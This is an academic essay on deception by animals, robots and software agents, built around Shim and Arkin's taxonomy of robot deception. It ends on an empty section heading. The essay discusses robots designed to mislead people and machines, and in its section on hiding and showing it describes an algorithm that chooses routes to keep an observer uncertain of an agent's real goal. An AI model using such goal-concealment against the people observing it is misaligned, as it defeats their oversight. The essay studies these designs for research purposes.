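# Deception among robots, animals and software agents, classified by who benefits

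## What deception means when the deceiver is not human

Animals, robots and software agents can mislead one another. A bird can scare a mammal off its food with a false warning, and a robot can draw a rival machine to the wrong place. Biologists, philosophers and roboticists call such acts deception, even though the deceiver may have no real intentions and the deceived no real beliefs. The word therefore needs a definition that requires neither. In 2013, Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin published a taxonomy of robot deception that classifies acts partly by whether they benefit the deceiver or the deceived.

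### A theft in the Kalahari

The fork-tailed drongo is an African bird that steals part of its food from other species. The zoologist Tom Flower tracked 50 ringed drongos in the Kalahari Desert for eleven months. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reported his resulting 2011 study of their thefts.

Drongos steal food from meerkats, small mongooses that dig for prey in the sand. A drongo perches near a group and gives an alarm call when a predator approaches, and the meerkats run for cover just as they would at another meerkat's alarm. Later, when a meerkat digs up something large, such as a gecko, the drongo gives an alarm call even though there is no predator. The meerkat drops the food and runs, and the drongo flies down and eats it.

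The drongo is the *deceiver*, the agent whose signal, behaviour or appearance misleads another. The meerkat is the *mark*, the agent that the deceiver misleads. The call is the *signal*. The *payoff* is what each agent gains or loses from the outcome, in this case one gecko. Biologists generally measure animals' payoffs in evolutionary fitness, meaning survival and offspring. A machine's payoff is a task score, or whatever utility its designers have assigned to the outcome.

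Flower played back recorded drongo calls to test whether meerkats respond to a drongo's false alarm as an alarm or as a threat from the drongo itself. Meerkats, and also pied babblers (ground-feeding birds that drongos rob more often), abandoned their food as readily for a false alarm as for a true one, but did not do so for other drongo calls. So they were responding to an alarm. Drongos benefit from the thefts. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, put stolen food at 23% of the biomass that drongos eat, counting thefts from all their victims.

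### The human account, and where it breaks

Philosophers usually say that one person deceives another by intentionally causing a false belief. Without the requirement of intention, spreading an honest mistake would count as deceit.

The best evidence that the drongo might act with intent comes from how it varies its calls. Flower and his co-authors counted 51 types of call in false alarms, 45 of them imitations of other species. They then gave 22 babblers some food and played each bird three alarms, twenty minutes apart. When all three were of the same type, the babblers went back to their food sooner after the last one. When the third was of a new type, they stayed away as long as before. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, wild drongos changed their call 74% of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failed theft, and a changed call then succeeded more often than a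 repeated one, but these last two findings are only just statistically significant (p-values of 0.039 and 0.045, the second from 60 attempts).

Some researchers take this kind of flexibility as a sign that an animal attributes mental states to others. Flower and colleagues are more cautious, and point out that similar behaviour in different species need not come from the same mechanism. Scientific American's *Deception in the Animal Kingdom* likewise presents the drongo's intent to deceive as a hypothesis. The caution seems right, because a simple rule that makes no reference to what a babbler thinks would produce the same record: repeat the last call if it worked, and switch to another if it failed.

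The human account doesn't settle whether the drongo deceives, and it gives the wrong answer for fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* copy the flashes with which females of another genus, *Photinus*, answer their mates. When a *Photinus* male flies towards the light, the *Photuris* female eats him. Biologists treat this as a core example of deception, yet, as Artiga and Paternotte (2017) observe in *Deception*, the firefly surely has no intentions or beliefs. They see a dilemma for anyone who starts from the human case. A definition that requires intention excludes the fireflies, but without that requirement nothing obvious is left to separate deceiving from being wrong.

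Simple robots raise the same difficulty. A robot might have a charging station and a lamp that other robots read as "station occupied". Its controller turns the lamp on whenever another robot approaches, whether or not the station is free. The other robots turn away, so this one never has to queue. The controller holds no representation of what another robot believes, so on the human account no deception has taken place, at least none by the robot.

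The problem also applies to the animal being deceived, since a meerkat may run from a drongo's call without forming any belief about hawks. *Exploring mechanisms underlying heterospecific alarm call responses in meerkats and yellow mongooses* describes two ways one species could come to respond to another's alarms: an inborn sensitivity to certain sounds, or an association learned by hearing the call together with whatever triggered it. Either would be enough to make the meerkat abandon its gecko.

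### Functional deception, and the problem of error

For non-human deceivers, researchers usually use the concept of *functional deception*, which they identify by an act's effects, or by the history of selection behind it, whether or not the deceiver intends to deceive. In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) applies the idea to the drongo. The bird may not intend to plant a false belief, but its call misinforms the meerkat, and natural selection has presumably maintained the behaviour because the drongo benefits when the meerkat runs.

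Each of the two mental conditions needs a substitute. Many writers replace the false belief with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's notion of *misinformation*. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of some other state. Birch explains that these probabilities are objective. They concern how likely a hawk is, given that an alarm has sounded, whether or not the meerkat has any belief about it.

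Artiga and Paternotte replace the intention to deceive with a fact about why the signal exists. They use a theory on which a thing's function is the reason it exists. A screwdriver has the function of driving screws because somebody made it for that, even if nobody ever uses it. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and not of making a thumping noise, because hearts were selected for pumping. On their view, a signal is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it does misinform. The firefly's flash gets that function from natural selection, and the robot's lamp gets it from the engineer who wrote the rule. The robot case does involve an intention, but it belongs to the engineer, who need not be involved when the lamp comes on. If the rule had instead emerged from training without any engineer thinking of it, the lamp's function would have to come from the history of training, as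 the flash's function comes from evolution. Birch allows for something close to this, since he counts learning alongside natural selection as a process that can explain why an agent responds as it does.

This account is useful only if it can distinguish deception from error. Suppose the charging robot has no such rule, only a broken sensor that reports the station as occupied when it is free. The lamp comes on and the other robots turn away, as misinformed as before. But this is a fault, not deception, and repairing the sensor would end it.

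Tufted capuchin monkeys have an alarm call for predators on the ground. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) describe how the monkeys also use it, in what the researchers call a functionally deceptive manner, to distract group members from food worth fighting over. A capuchin that mistakes a moving shadow for a cat gives the same false call, and its neighbours run just as far. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, this monkey has not deceived anyone. The alarm it gives exists because alarms warned of real predators often enough to be useful, so misinforming is not part of its function.

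The payoffs from a single false alarm cannot settle whether it was a mistake or a deception. The capuchin that took fright at a shadow might return to find the best fruit unattended, and it would then have gained from its neighbours' flight just as a cheat would. A cheat is distinguished by a pattern across many calls. Skyrms, who includes gain and loss in his definition, therefore requires the misinformation to be sent *systematically* to the sender's benefit. These writers disagree about whether a definition should mention gain and loss at all or rest on function alone.

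Apparent deception in the field can be hard to interpret. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* found that the rate of apparently deceptive alarms rose when competition for food was high. This would be expected if the monkeys used the call, a "chuck", as a trick to get food, but also if they gave it in distress when others crowded them. The study acknowledges that the call may be a distress cry, in which case it would not be false. The drongo evidence is stronger on this point because Flower's playbacks showed that victims respond to the false call as they do to the true one.

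### Signals, cues and the sender-receiver game

The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of others, that evolved because it does so, and that works because the response to it has also evolved. Artiga and Paternotte describe this definition as widely embraced. A *cue* also carries information, but it did not evolve for that purpose. Lengthening days, for example, are a cue to some plants that spring has begun. A meerkat can learn about hawks from a drongo's call, which is a signal, and a drongo can learn about geckos from a meerkat's digging, which is a cue. For robots, one can draw the line by design, so the lamp is a signal, while the whine of a motor that happens to give away a robot's position is a cue.

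The drongo's alarm call is harder to classify than it looks. If drongos called only to warn other drongos, a meerkat that listened in would be exploiting a cue. But *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* cites the drongo as a species that calls to other species, to the benefit of both, and on that reading the call is also a signal to the animals that drongos deceive.

Deception can work without a signal. The sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, looks like seaweed, and its disguise succeeds when a predator does not respond to it at all. Artiga and Paternotte use cases like this to argue against definitions that cover only signals. The theory is still most exact for signals, thanks to a simple model from game theory.

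The model has two players, a *sender* and a *receiver*. Chance puts the world in one of several possible states, which only the sender sees. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver sees it and chooses an act, and each player gets a payoff that depends on the state and the act (and on the signal too, if sending it lowers the sender's payoff). The sender's strategy is a rule that gives a signal for every state, and the receiver's is a rule that gives an act for every signal. Either rule could be written out as a list, so the same model can describe people, birds and very simple machines.

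A drongo can use a false alarm to take food from a meerkat. In one state, a hawk is near. In the other, there is no hawk and the meerkat is holding a gecko. The drongo can call or keep quiet, and the meerkat can run or stay. The meerkat does best to run in the first state and stay in the second, but in the second state the drongo does best if the meerkat runs. The drongo therefore gives the alarm in both states, and the meerkat, which has only the sound to go by, must respond the same way in both.

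A meerkat may go on running from the drongo's alarms because ignoring a genuine one could kill it. National Geographic reports that drongos give false alarms about three times as often as true ones, so roughly one alarm in four is genuine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a meerkat loses one meal each time it runs, and that one in a hundred of the genuine alarms it ignored would end in its death. A meerkat that ignored 400 alarms would then keep 400 meals but, on average, die once. With years of foraging ahead of it, the animal does better to run. The advantage of running would shrink if the drongo gave false alarms more often, and at some point the meerkat would do better to ignore the call. The babblers that lost interest in a repeated alarm had moved some way toward ignoring it.

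The model assigns each player a payoff for every combination of state and act, without describing what either player thinks. We can therefore work out who benefits from a deception, as long as we specify a *baseline* for comparison. A meerkat that loses a gecko to a drongo's false alarm is worse off than if the drongo had kept quiet. Whether victims are worse off than they would be without drongos is less obvious, at least for babblers. Radford, Bell and colleagues (2010), in *Singing for Your Supper*, watched 27 babblers in the two minutes before and the two minutes after a drongo perched overhead. With the drongo on watch, the babblers looked up less, spread out further and caught more food per minute. The comparison excludes any period with an alarm call, and therefore the times when drongos steal food by false alarm, so it shows that a regular victim can get some benefit from the agent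 that robs it, but not that babblers gain on balance.

Researchers can, at least in principle, measure gains and losses of this kind in a bird or a robot without access to its thoughts, if it has any. If the definition of deception doesn't require intention, can deceptive acts be classified by who benefits?

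## A taxonomy of robot deception built on three questions

Shim and Arkin's *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013) classifies deceptive acts in human-robot interaction (HRI) by three questions: whom the robot deceives, for whose benefit, and by what means. Shim and Arkin had found no basic definitions of robot deception to build on, so they reviewed work in psychology and biology as well as robotics.

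Each question has two possible answers. The mark is either human (H) or nonhuman (N), such as another robot or an animal. Deception that benefits the robot is *self-oriented* (S), and deception that benefits the mark is *other-oriented* (O). Deception through the robot's body is *physical* (P), and deception through its actions is *behavioural* (B). This gives eight classes, each named by its three letters. In H-O-B, for example, a robot deceives a human, for the human's benefit, through its behaviour. Shim and Arkin's example is a physiotherapy robot that shows patients a lower force than they are actually exerting, so that they push harder.

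In four of the eight classes, the target of the deception is nonhuman. Shim and Arkin reprinted the scheme in 2014 and reviewed eleven existing projects, which supply the examples below.

| Class | In plain words | Shim and Arkin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| N-S-P | A robot's body or appearance misleads a machine or an animal, for the robot's benefit | None |
| N-S-B | A robot's behaviour misleads a machine or an animal, for the robot's benefit | A robot that misleads a searcher about its hiding place; robots that evolved misleading signals about food; robots modelled on squirrels and on mobbing birds |
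| N-O-P | A robot's body or appearance misleads a machine or an animal, for the benefit of that machine or animal | None |
| N-O-B | A robot's behaviour misleads a machine or an animal, for the benefit of that machine or animal | A robot sheepdog |

The two empty rows are easy to fill with invented cases. A robot painted the colour of a warehouse floor to hide it from a rival's camera would belong in N-S-P. A robot shaped like a hawk, placed beside a field of poisoned grain to keep songbirds away, would belong in N-O-P. The sheepdog is the only real example of other-oriented deception with a nonhuman target, and even that is doubtful. Shim and Arkin include it because the robot deceives the sheep to control the flock, but they don't say what the sheep gain.

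The lack of examples is not surprising, given the scheme's purpose. In *The benefits of other-oriented robot deception in human-robot interaction*, Shim (2017) went on to develop robots that deceive people for those people's own good. Shim and Arkin arrived at the other-oriented classes with nonhuman targets by combining the answers to the three questions in every possible way, which did not require examples.

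The scheme covers only robots as deceivers, but the same questions can be asked about animals. The drongo's false alarm and the *Photuris* firefly's flash would both be N-S-B, and the sea dragon's resemblance to seaweed would be N-S-P.

### Classes of interaction

Shim and Arkin say that they based their three dimensions on interactions, and they call them interaction object, interaction goal and interaction type. They classify encounters between a deceiver and a mark, so one robot can appear in several classes without any change to its design. For example, the charging robot's lamp wrongly signals to other robots that the station is occupied. The deception is N-S-B when another robot turns away, but H-S-B when a technician sees the same lamp and leaves to look for a free station. The robot's controller is the same in both cases, and it need not distinguish between technicians and robots.

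Conversely, machines with very different designs can share a class. Alan Wagner and Arkin gave their hiding robot an algorithm that compares what each side would gain or lose from each combination of actions. The robots of Dario Floreano's group acquired their misleading signals through artificial evolution. Shim and Arkin put both in N-S-B, which is correct if the classes describe encounters.

The scheme suits functional deception because an observer can identify the mark without knowing what goes on inside the deceiver. However, an act with several marks may need several codes. A false alarm that reaches a robot and its human operator is both N and H, and if it leaves the robot better off and the operator worse off, the second letter may differ too.

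The third question fits this picture less well. Shim and Arkin define behavioural deception partly by the robot's mental representations and higher cognitive complexity, which are facts about the deceiver alone. The second question could also be said to concern only the deceiver, since a goal seems to belong to the agent that has it. The distinction between self-oriented and other-oriented deception began as one between people's motives.

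### Diaries of everyday lies

In *Robot Deception*, a summary of the dissertation project, Shim credits the distinction to the psychologist Bella DePaulo and gives the example of a white lie, "you look great today!", told to make somebody feel good.

In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 college students and 70 people from the local community to keep a diary for seven days. Participants recorded every social exchange that lasted ten minutes or more, and every lie they told, even in a shorter exchange. They were told to count any time they intentionally tried to mislead someone as a lie. For each lie, they wrote down what it was and why they had told it, then rated it on nine-point scales. The students reported about two lies a day and the community members about one, for a total of 1,535 lies.

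Coders then sorted the lies by the reasons participants gave for them. They called a lie self-centred if it protected or advanced the liar's interests or feelings, and other-oriented if it did this for somebody else. In one self-centred lie, a participant told a caller that an out-of-date phone number was current, because the caller was after money. In an other-oriented lie, a participant told a woman in chemotherapy that she looked well, so as not to add to her worries. On average, 45% of a student's lies were self-centred and 26% other-oriented, compared with 57% and 24% for a community member. Most of the remaining lies either served neither purpose, such as those told to entertain or to follow a convention, or could not be classified. DePaulo and colleagues left malicious lies out of the other-oriented class, but these made up less than 3% of the lies in either group.

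Serota (2010) calls this the best and most cited research on how often people lie, but notes that both samples were small. The ratio of roughly two to one appeared in both groups, which is some reassurance, but it varied with the sex of the liar and the target. When male students lied to other men, 66% of the lies were self-centred and 8% other-oriented. When female students lied to other women, each kind made up 35%. So even among people, who benefits from a lie seems to depend on the target as well as the liar.

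The term "other-oriented" has a narrower meaning in robotics than in psychology. In the diaries, the "other" could be anyone except the liar. One participant lied about the cost per square foot to make money for the company, and DePaulo and colleagues count this as other-oriented, although the lie was almost certainly not meant to help the person who heard the false price. Shim and Arkin use the term only when the deception is meant to benefit the one deceived. The diary figures therefore show only that this kind of deception probably accounts for less than a quarter of people's everyday lies.

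Who benefits from a lie can also depend on how benefit is measured. DePaulo and colleagues asked participants, but not the people they had lied to, how each of them would have felt if the participant had told the truth. Both students and community members thought the other person would have felt slightly worse than they would themselves (5.8 against 5.5 for students, and 6.0 against 5.5 for community members, on a scale where 9 is "much worse"). So although participants' stated reasons for lying were mainly self-serving, they estimated that their lies protected the other person's feelings slightly more than their own.

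### What a machine has in place of a motive

A person can explain why they lied, though the explanation may be self-serving. With a robot, "for whose benefit" might refer to what its designer wanted, the function of the behaviour, or the act's actual effect. These usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose an engineer writes a rule by which one warehouse robot falsely reports a corridor as blocked, to keep a second robot away from a wet floor. The second robot takes a longer route, runs out of battery and never delivers its load. This is other-oriented deception if judged by the engineer's aim, but not if judged by the outcome.

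Shim and Arkin seem to classify by aim, since they label this dimension "goal (reason)". They also planned experiments to find out whether the people deceived would benefit, which suggests that they think the intended benefit has to be verified. When a robot or a sheep is deceived, the check has to rely on what it gained or lost, because it can't say afterwards whether it is glad to have been misled.

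The kinds of benefit also differ between humans and robots. Most of the self-centred lies in the diaries were told for psychological reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment or winning esteem. Among the students, these made up 27% of all lies, against 19% told for personal gain or convenience. Among the community members, the figures were 37% and 20%. Lies told for the sake of others were likewise meant to spare them worry, embarrassment or hurt feelings. Unless a robot has feelings, a lie can bring it only the material benefits, which are the smaller part of the human category: time, energy, physical safety or a better score at some task. Animals are a less clear case, since a false signal might calm or frighten them.

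Words for kindness are also hard to apply to robots. DePaulo and Kashy describe other-oriented lies as altruistic, and *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (Shim and Arkin, 2016) defines the robotic version as benevolent. If the robot has no concern for anyone, "benevolent" can only describe its designers or loosely mean that the one deceived ends up better off.

In self-oriented deception, it is not obvious what counts as a robot's own benefit. Wagner and Arkin imagine a military robot at a base that is about to be overrun. It should hide, because attackers who find it will gain valuable information and hardware. The army would bear that loss, and the robot has something to lose only in the sense that its designers gave capture a low number in its table of outcomes. A drongo that gives a false alarm, by contrast, gets to eat the gecko itself. "Self-oriented" is thus a more literal description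 of an animal than of a robot, for which "self" often has to include the owner. If we don't include the owner, many robot deceptions benefit neither the robot nor the mark, and the scheme has no letter for a third party.

### A definition that covers half the scheme

Before the taxonomy appeared, Arkin's laboratory already defined deception as a false communication that "tends to benefit the communicator". Wagner and Arkin took this definition, in their 2009 and 2011 papers, from Bond and Robinson, who had surveyed deception in plants, fireflies, octopuses, chimpanzees and humans in 1988.

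Wagner and Arkin chose this definition because they wanted one that covers deception whether or not it is conscious or intended. They had considered a definition from game theory, in which an agent deceives by choosing actions that manipulate another's beliefs and then taking advantage of the mistaken inferences. They thought this was too closely tied to its mathematical framework and a poor fit for the many passive, unintentional cases in biology.

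But Bond and Robinson's definition usually requires the deceiver to gain, and other-oriented deception doesn't meet that condition, or meets it only by chance. In applying the definition, Wagner and Arkin reason that a false communication implies a conflict between deceiver and mark, so their robot looks for conflict when it decides whether a situation calls for deception. The physiotherapy robot has no conflict with its patient, because both do well if the patient recovers. A robot that deceived only opponents would give that patient the correct figure. Shim and Arkin, by contrast, want a robot to be able to deceive people for their good even at its own expense.

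The words "tends to" do not reconcile the two positions. They allow for exceptions, such as a drongo whose trick fails once, but not for a whole class of acts that somebody designed to benefit the other party.

The distinction between S and O requires counting the robot's benefit apart from the mark's, for instance as the robot's own battery charge or safety. The designers of the physiotherapy robot could instead assign it a high utility whenever the patient improves. It would then benefit from its own deception, as Bond and Robinson's definition requires. But the same reasoning applies to any robot that pursues the goals its designers gave it, so every successful deception would benefit the deceiver and the distinction would disappear.

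The remaining option is to drop the sender-benefit condition. Shim and Arkin in effect did this in 2014, though they did not discuss the older definition. They took their account of how deception works from J. B. Bell and Barton Whaley, who divide it into hiding what is true and showing what is false, and neither half mentions who gains. On this approach, one first establishes that an act is deceptive and then asks whom it benefits. Bond and Robinson's definition would then describe only the self-oriented half of the taxonomy, four of its eight classes. Wagner and Arkin's own robot falls in that half, since Shim and Arkin classify it as N-S-B. This seems the best reading of the taxonomy, because its other-oriented classes would be close to contradictory on the older definition.

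### The colour-changing robot

The only example of physical deception among the eleven projects is a soft robot from Harvard University. Shim and Arkin classify it as H-S-P, meaning that it deceives humans, for its own benefit, through its body. It is a useful test of the scheme because each of the three letters can be questioned.

The soft robot built by Morin, Shepherd and colleagues has four rubbery limbs and two sets of narrow channels (Popular Science, *New stretchy soft chameleon robot can change colors and hide any environment*, 2012). Air forced through one set makes it walk or crawl, and dyes in the other change its colour. Their paper *Camouflage and Display for Soft Machines* (2012) reports that such channels can also alter a machine's contrast, pattern, apparent shape, luminescence and surface temperature, and can change its colour in visible and infrared light at the same time.

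Shim and Arkin justify their choice by saying that the robot used physical representations, which explains the P. They give no reason for the H, and camouflage isn't aimed at people in particular. Popular Science presents the robot as something neither animals nor people would notice. National Geographic's *Robots in disguise* describes a possible use in field experiments, in which a researcher would vary the robot's colour, pattern and temperature to see how predators and prey react with no scientists nearby. The robot would then be deceiving animals, so the first letter would be N. It would also be N if the disguise fooled another machine's infrared camera. Shim and Arkin's example of H-S-P could therefore fill the empty N-S-P row, although the field experiments were only an ambition when National Geographic wrote about them.

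The S code is just as doubtful. In such an experiment the researcher gets the data, and the robot gets nothing unless somebody has given it a score for staying hidden. The disguise isn't meant to help the animal it fools, either. The beneficiary is a third party, which the taxonomy leaves out, so the case can be coded S only if "self" includes the people who run the robot.

The same dyes can also make the robot conspicuous, in which case it deceives nobody. National Geographic mentions that it could switch from blending in to standing out at the end of an experiment, so that people could find it again. Stephen Morin, who led the work, told the Harvard Gazette that such simple channels can either camouflage an object or display where it is. So it makes little sense to give the robot itself a code, because the classification depends on who is looking at it, what colour it is at the time, and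 who gains if it goes unseen.

The remaining letter, P, is the only one for which Shim and Arkin give a reason. They describe the robot as changing colour automatically to match its surroundings. But according to National Geographic, Morin had to prepare the coloured liquids beforehand and pump them in through tubes, so a person, not the robot, chose the disguise. A later version that sensed its background and picked its own colours would be harder to assign a letter, because it would deceive through both its appearance and its behaviour.

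## Physical and behavioural deception

In their third question, Shim and Arkin combine two tests: whether the deceiver misleads the mark with its body or its actions, and how much cognition the deception requires. Physical deception is supposed to require little cognition, and behavioural deception is supposed to require more, including mental representations.

The tests of channel and computation often agree, because a painted shell needs no computation and a well-timed bluff may need a lot. They disagree about the charging robot, which misleads others by switching on a lamp. That is an action, but the rule behind it is very simple, so the deception counts as behavioural only if channel is the test. They would also disagree about a soft robot that worked out what a particular camera could see and coloured itself to match, because it would deceive through its appearance but use a good deal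 of computation.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a 2010 experiment by Kazunori Terada and Akira Ito, in which a robot moved slowly at first and then suddenly faster than people expected, leaving participants feeling outwitted. Shim and Arkin classify this as behavioural deception. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (2025), use the same distinction but classify it as physical. They also count it as physical when a robot playing rock-paper-scissors changes its hand gesture after seeing its opponent's move. But when a robot makes a happy gesture at somebody's wrong answers, they call the deception mental, their word for behavioural. Both robots deceive by moving their bodies, but only the happy gesture imitates a state of mind, so the label seems to depend on what the robot misrepresents, which is neither of the original tests.

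### Mitchell's four levels

In 1986 Robert Mitchell proposed sorting animal deception into four levels by what controls it. *Detecting Animal Deception* (Courtland, 2015) explains these levels. At level one, nothing the target does can change the deceiver's act or appearance during the deceiver's lifetime, though selection may change the species over generations. Some butterflies, for instance, have wingtips that look like the heads of their predators. An animal that always performed the same deceptive act would also belong here, so the level covers both appearance and behaviour.

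At level two, the deceiver responds to what another animal does, but always in the same way. The angler fish has a worm-like lure between its eyes, which it moves only when prey is present. The *Photuris* firefly and the charging robot seem to fit this level too.

Level three requires learning. A dog may discover that people pet it more when it limps, and start limping around them. It has to connect the limp with the petting, but it need not have any idea what people believe about its foot. The drongo's changes of call would also fit this level if the bird's next call depends on whether its last one worked.

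A level-four deceiver plans the deception before acting and adjusts the plan to the mark's past and present behaviour. On Courtland's account, it represents the mark's mental states and sets out to change them. People do this, but Courtland considers it an open question whether any other animal does. If every member of a species deceives in exactly the same way, the behaviour is probably an adaptation at level one or two. The difficult disputes are over whether a behaviour belongs at level three or four, because an animal that learned a trick by trial and error can look just like one that planned it.

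Mitchell later expanded the scheme to six levels, including one for pretence and imaginative planning. *Everybody Lies* applies the original four levels to bacteria, plants and fungi as well as animals, which is possible because deception at the lowest level requires no mental abilities.

Mitchell's levels correspond only to the cognition test, and they divide it more finely than Shim and Arkin do. For example, the firefly and the drongo are both N-S-B, but Mitchell's scheme would probably separate them. The levels may be easier to apply to robots than to animals, because an engineer can read a robot's program to see whether a deceptive act is fixed or conditional, and check the training history to see whether the robot learned it.

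### Tactical deception in primates

*Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) distinguishes flexible deception from camouflage and mimicry, in which the deceptive display is permanent. It defines tactical deception as an animal's occasional use of a usually honest act from its normal repertoire in a different context, where a familiar individual is likely to misinterpret it, to the actor's advantage. In one case, a baboon being chased by an aggressor suddenly stared at the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator. There was nothing there, but the pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

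The restriction to familiar individuals matters because group members can learn to recognise a trick that an animal repeats too often. Whiten and Byrne therefore expected tactical deception to be rare, and they sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists to gather scattered sightings. They sorted the resulting 75 records, which include some published cases, into five classes by function.

| Class | Example |
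|---|---|
| Concealment | A gorilla noticed an edible vine in a tree, sat down and groomed herself until the others had passed, then climbed up and took it |
| Distraction | A chimpanzee walked away from a feeding site, the rest of the group followed, and he returned alone for the bananas |
| Creating an image | A low-ranking gorilla built six nests in about 40 minutes, moving closer each time to an infant that interested her |
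| Using another animal as a tool | A young baboon screamed as if under attack, and an adult male ran up, so that the female feeding there retreated and left her food to the youngster |
| Deflecting a threat onto a "fall guy" | When a higher-ranking male approached, a young macaque attacked a nearby female, and the older male joined in chasing her |

These classes describe what the deceiver achieves. Whiten and Byrne separately consider what it would have to represent about other animals. In one of their cases, a female baboon took 20 minutes to move two metres to a place behind a rock, where she groomed a young male. The leader of her group could see her back and the top of her head, but not her arms. Whiten and Byrne take this as evidence that she was adjusting to what the leader could see. By contrast, a male chimpanzee who covered his erection when an older male appeared might have followed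 a simple rule about where to put his hands. Both animals concealed something, but possibly through different mental processes, which Shim and Arkin's third question does not distinguish.

Many of the records are weak evidence because they describe a single event that nobody can repeat. Courtland quotes the primatologist Irwin Bernstein's objection: "The plural of 'anecdote' is not 'data'." Whiten and Byrne themselves accept that no single observation can settle whether a species deceives intentionally. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* draws on a larger catalogue and adjusts for how much researchers have studied each group, though this can't make an individual record more reliable. After the adjustment, chimpanzees and baboons still showed disproportionately high levels of deception, and the records that imply an understanding of others' intentions came mainly from great apes.

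Tactical deception always meets the sender-benefit condition because its definition includes an advantage to the actor. The definition doesn't require the target to lose anything. For example, female baboons often groom a mother when they want to reach her infant. Whiten and Byrne allow that the grooming may fully compensate the mother, and doubt that she is fooled at all.

The loser may also be someone other than the mark. When the young baboon screamed, the adult male was deceived but lost little except the effort of running over. The female lost her food, although she presumably knew she had not attacked anyone. In Whiten and Byrne's terms, the male is the "dupe" and the female is the "target". Shim and Arkin's second question covers only the deceiver and the mark, so it would leave out her loss.

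### Hiding the true and showing the false

A third approach comes from the study of war and stage magic. In *Cheating and Deception*, Bell and Whaley (1982) divide deception into hiding and showing, a division Shim and Arkin borrowed, and hold that every deception involves some of both. In Bell and Whaley's scheme, a deceiver can hide the truth by *masking* it so that nobody sees it, *repackaging* it as something else, or *dazzling* the target with confusion. The deceiver can show something false by *mimicking* another thing, *inventing* an alternative reality, or *decoying* attention elsewhere.

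Mongol armies raised clouds of dust either to conceal their movements or to make their forces look larger. The riders did much the same thing in both cases, but the first use hid the truth and the second showed something false. The distinction between hiding and showing therefore depends on what the mark fails to notice or wrongly accepts, not on whether the deceiver uses its body or its behaviour.

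The division doesn't depend on who benefits either. The warehouse robot that falsely reports a blocked corridor to keep another robot off a wet floor could instead cover the marker the other robot uses to find the corridor. That would hide the truth for the same good purpose. Either trick would work equally well for a robot whose designers wanted the corridor clear for it. Shim and Arkin could therefore use the division to generate deceptive gestures meant to benefit the one being deceived.

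Hiding can also take a lot of activity. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, wrote programs for software agents that choose routes that conceal their destinations. In their example, a driver in Paris has three possible destinations and takes a road that makes some progress towards all of them.

At each step, one of the programs calculates how probable each destination would look to an observer. It then chooses whichever move towards the real destination leaves the observer most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each destination. Three equally likely destinations give about 1.58 bits. When the observer is sure of the destination, the entropy is zero. If a false destination stops being plausible, the program leaves it out of the calculation.

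In an experiment, 69 participants identified the goals of these agents less reliably than those of an honest agent, although the goals became clearer as the routes went on. Liu and colleagues say that their programs have no explicit model of the observer, yet this one calculates what an observer would infer. It is unclear whether that counts as a mental representation, so even someone with the code might struggle to apply Shim and Arkin's cognition test.

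### Four hard cases

The next table applies all four schemes to cases that are hard to classify under at least one of them. The plover drags a wing as if injured and so leads a predator away from its nest. The robot follows a fixed rule to drive towards an empty loading bay when a rival is near, before turning to the full one.

| Case | Physical or behavioural? | Mitchell's level | Tactical deception? | Hiding or showing? |
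|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick insect that looks like a twig | Physical on both tests | One | No, its appearance is permanent | Mainly hiding, by repackaging |
| Plover feigning injury | Behavioural by channel; cognition uncertain | Two, unless it learns or plans | No, the predator is not a familiar individual | Showing, by mimicking and decoying |
| Robot that heads for the wrong bay | Behavioural by channel, physical by cognition | Two | Possibly, as distraction | Showing, by decoying |
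| Monkey that keeps quiet about food | Behavioural, if doing nothing counts as behaviour | Two, three or four | Yes, as concealment, if the silence is a departure from its usual calls | Hiding, by masking |

The stick insect is the easiest to classify, though even its disguise depends partly on behaviour, since it looks less like a twig when it walks. The main uncertainty about the plover is its level. A bird that reacts to every predator in the same way is at level two, and placing it higher would require evidence that it learns from its results or plans ahead.

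The robot is the clearest example of how Shim and Arkin's two tests can conflict. Esposito and colleagues tested similar movements on people and report that a robot deceived them more successfully by heading for a false target and then switching than by staying midway between two targets, although people adapted to the trick over repeated encounters. Esposito and colleagues classify both movements as physical deception, but both are behavioural when classified by channel.

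Silence is hard to classify because the deceiver may do nothing. The University of Maryland's *Examples of deceit* includes rhesus macaques, which withhold their food calls unless relatives are nearby. If they follow an inborn rule to call only when relatives are near, this would be at level two. Whether the silence misinforms anyone, in Skyrms's sense, depends on how often monkeys normally call when they find food. If they usually call, silence raises the probability that there is no food, so a monkey that stays quiet beside a full bush misinforms the others. Silence gives the others almost no information if monkeys rarely call, and a quiet monkey is then only failing to share.

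Some concealment is more active. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006) had chimpanzees compete for food with a human who could pull it out of their reach. In one experiment, the chimpanzees had to reach for the food through either a clear or an opaque tunnel. Melis and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees conceal both sights and sounds from a competitor.

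Shim and Arkin's labels would be easier to apply if P and B recorded only the channel, which an observer can usually identify from outside. Mitchell's levels could then describe the mechanism separately, where it is known. The charging robot's lamp and the robot's detour would both be behavioural deception at level two, and nobody would have to decide whether such a simple rule involves mental representations.

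### What recent classifications sort by

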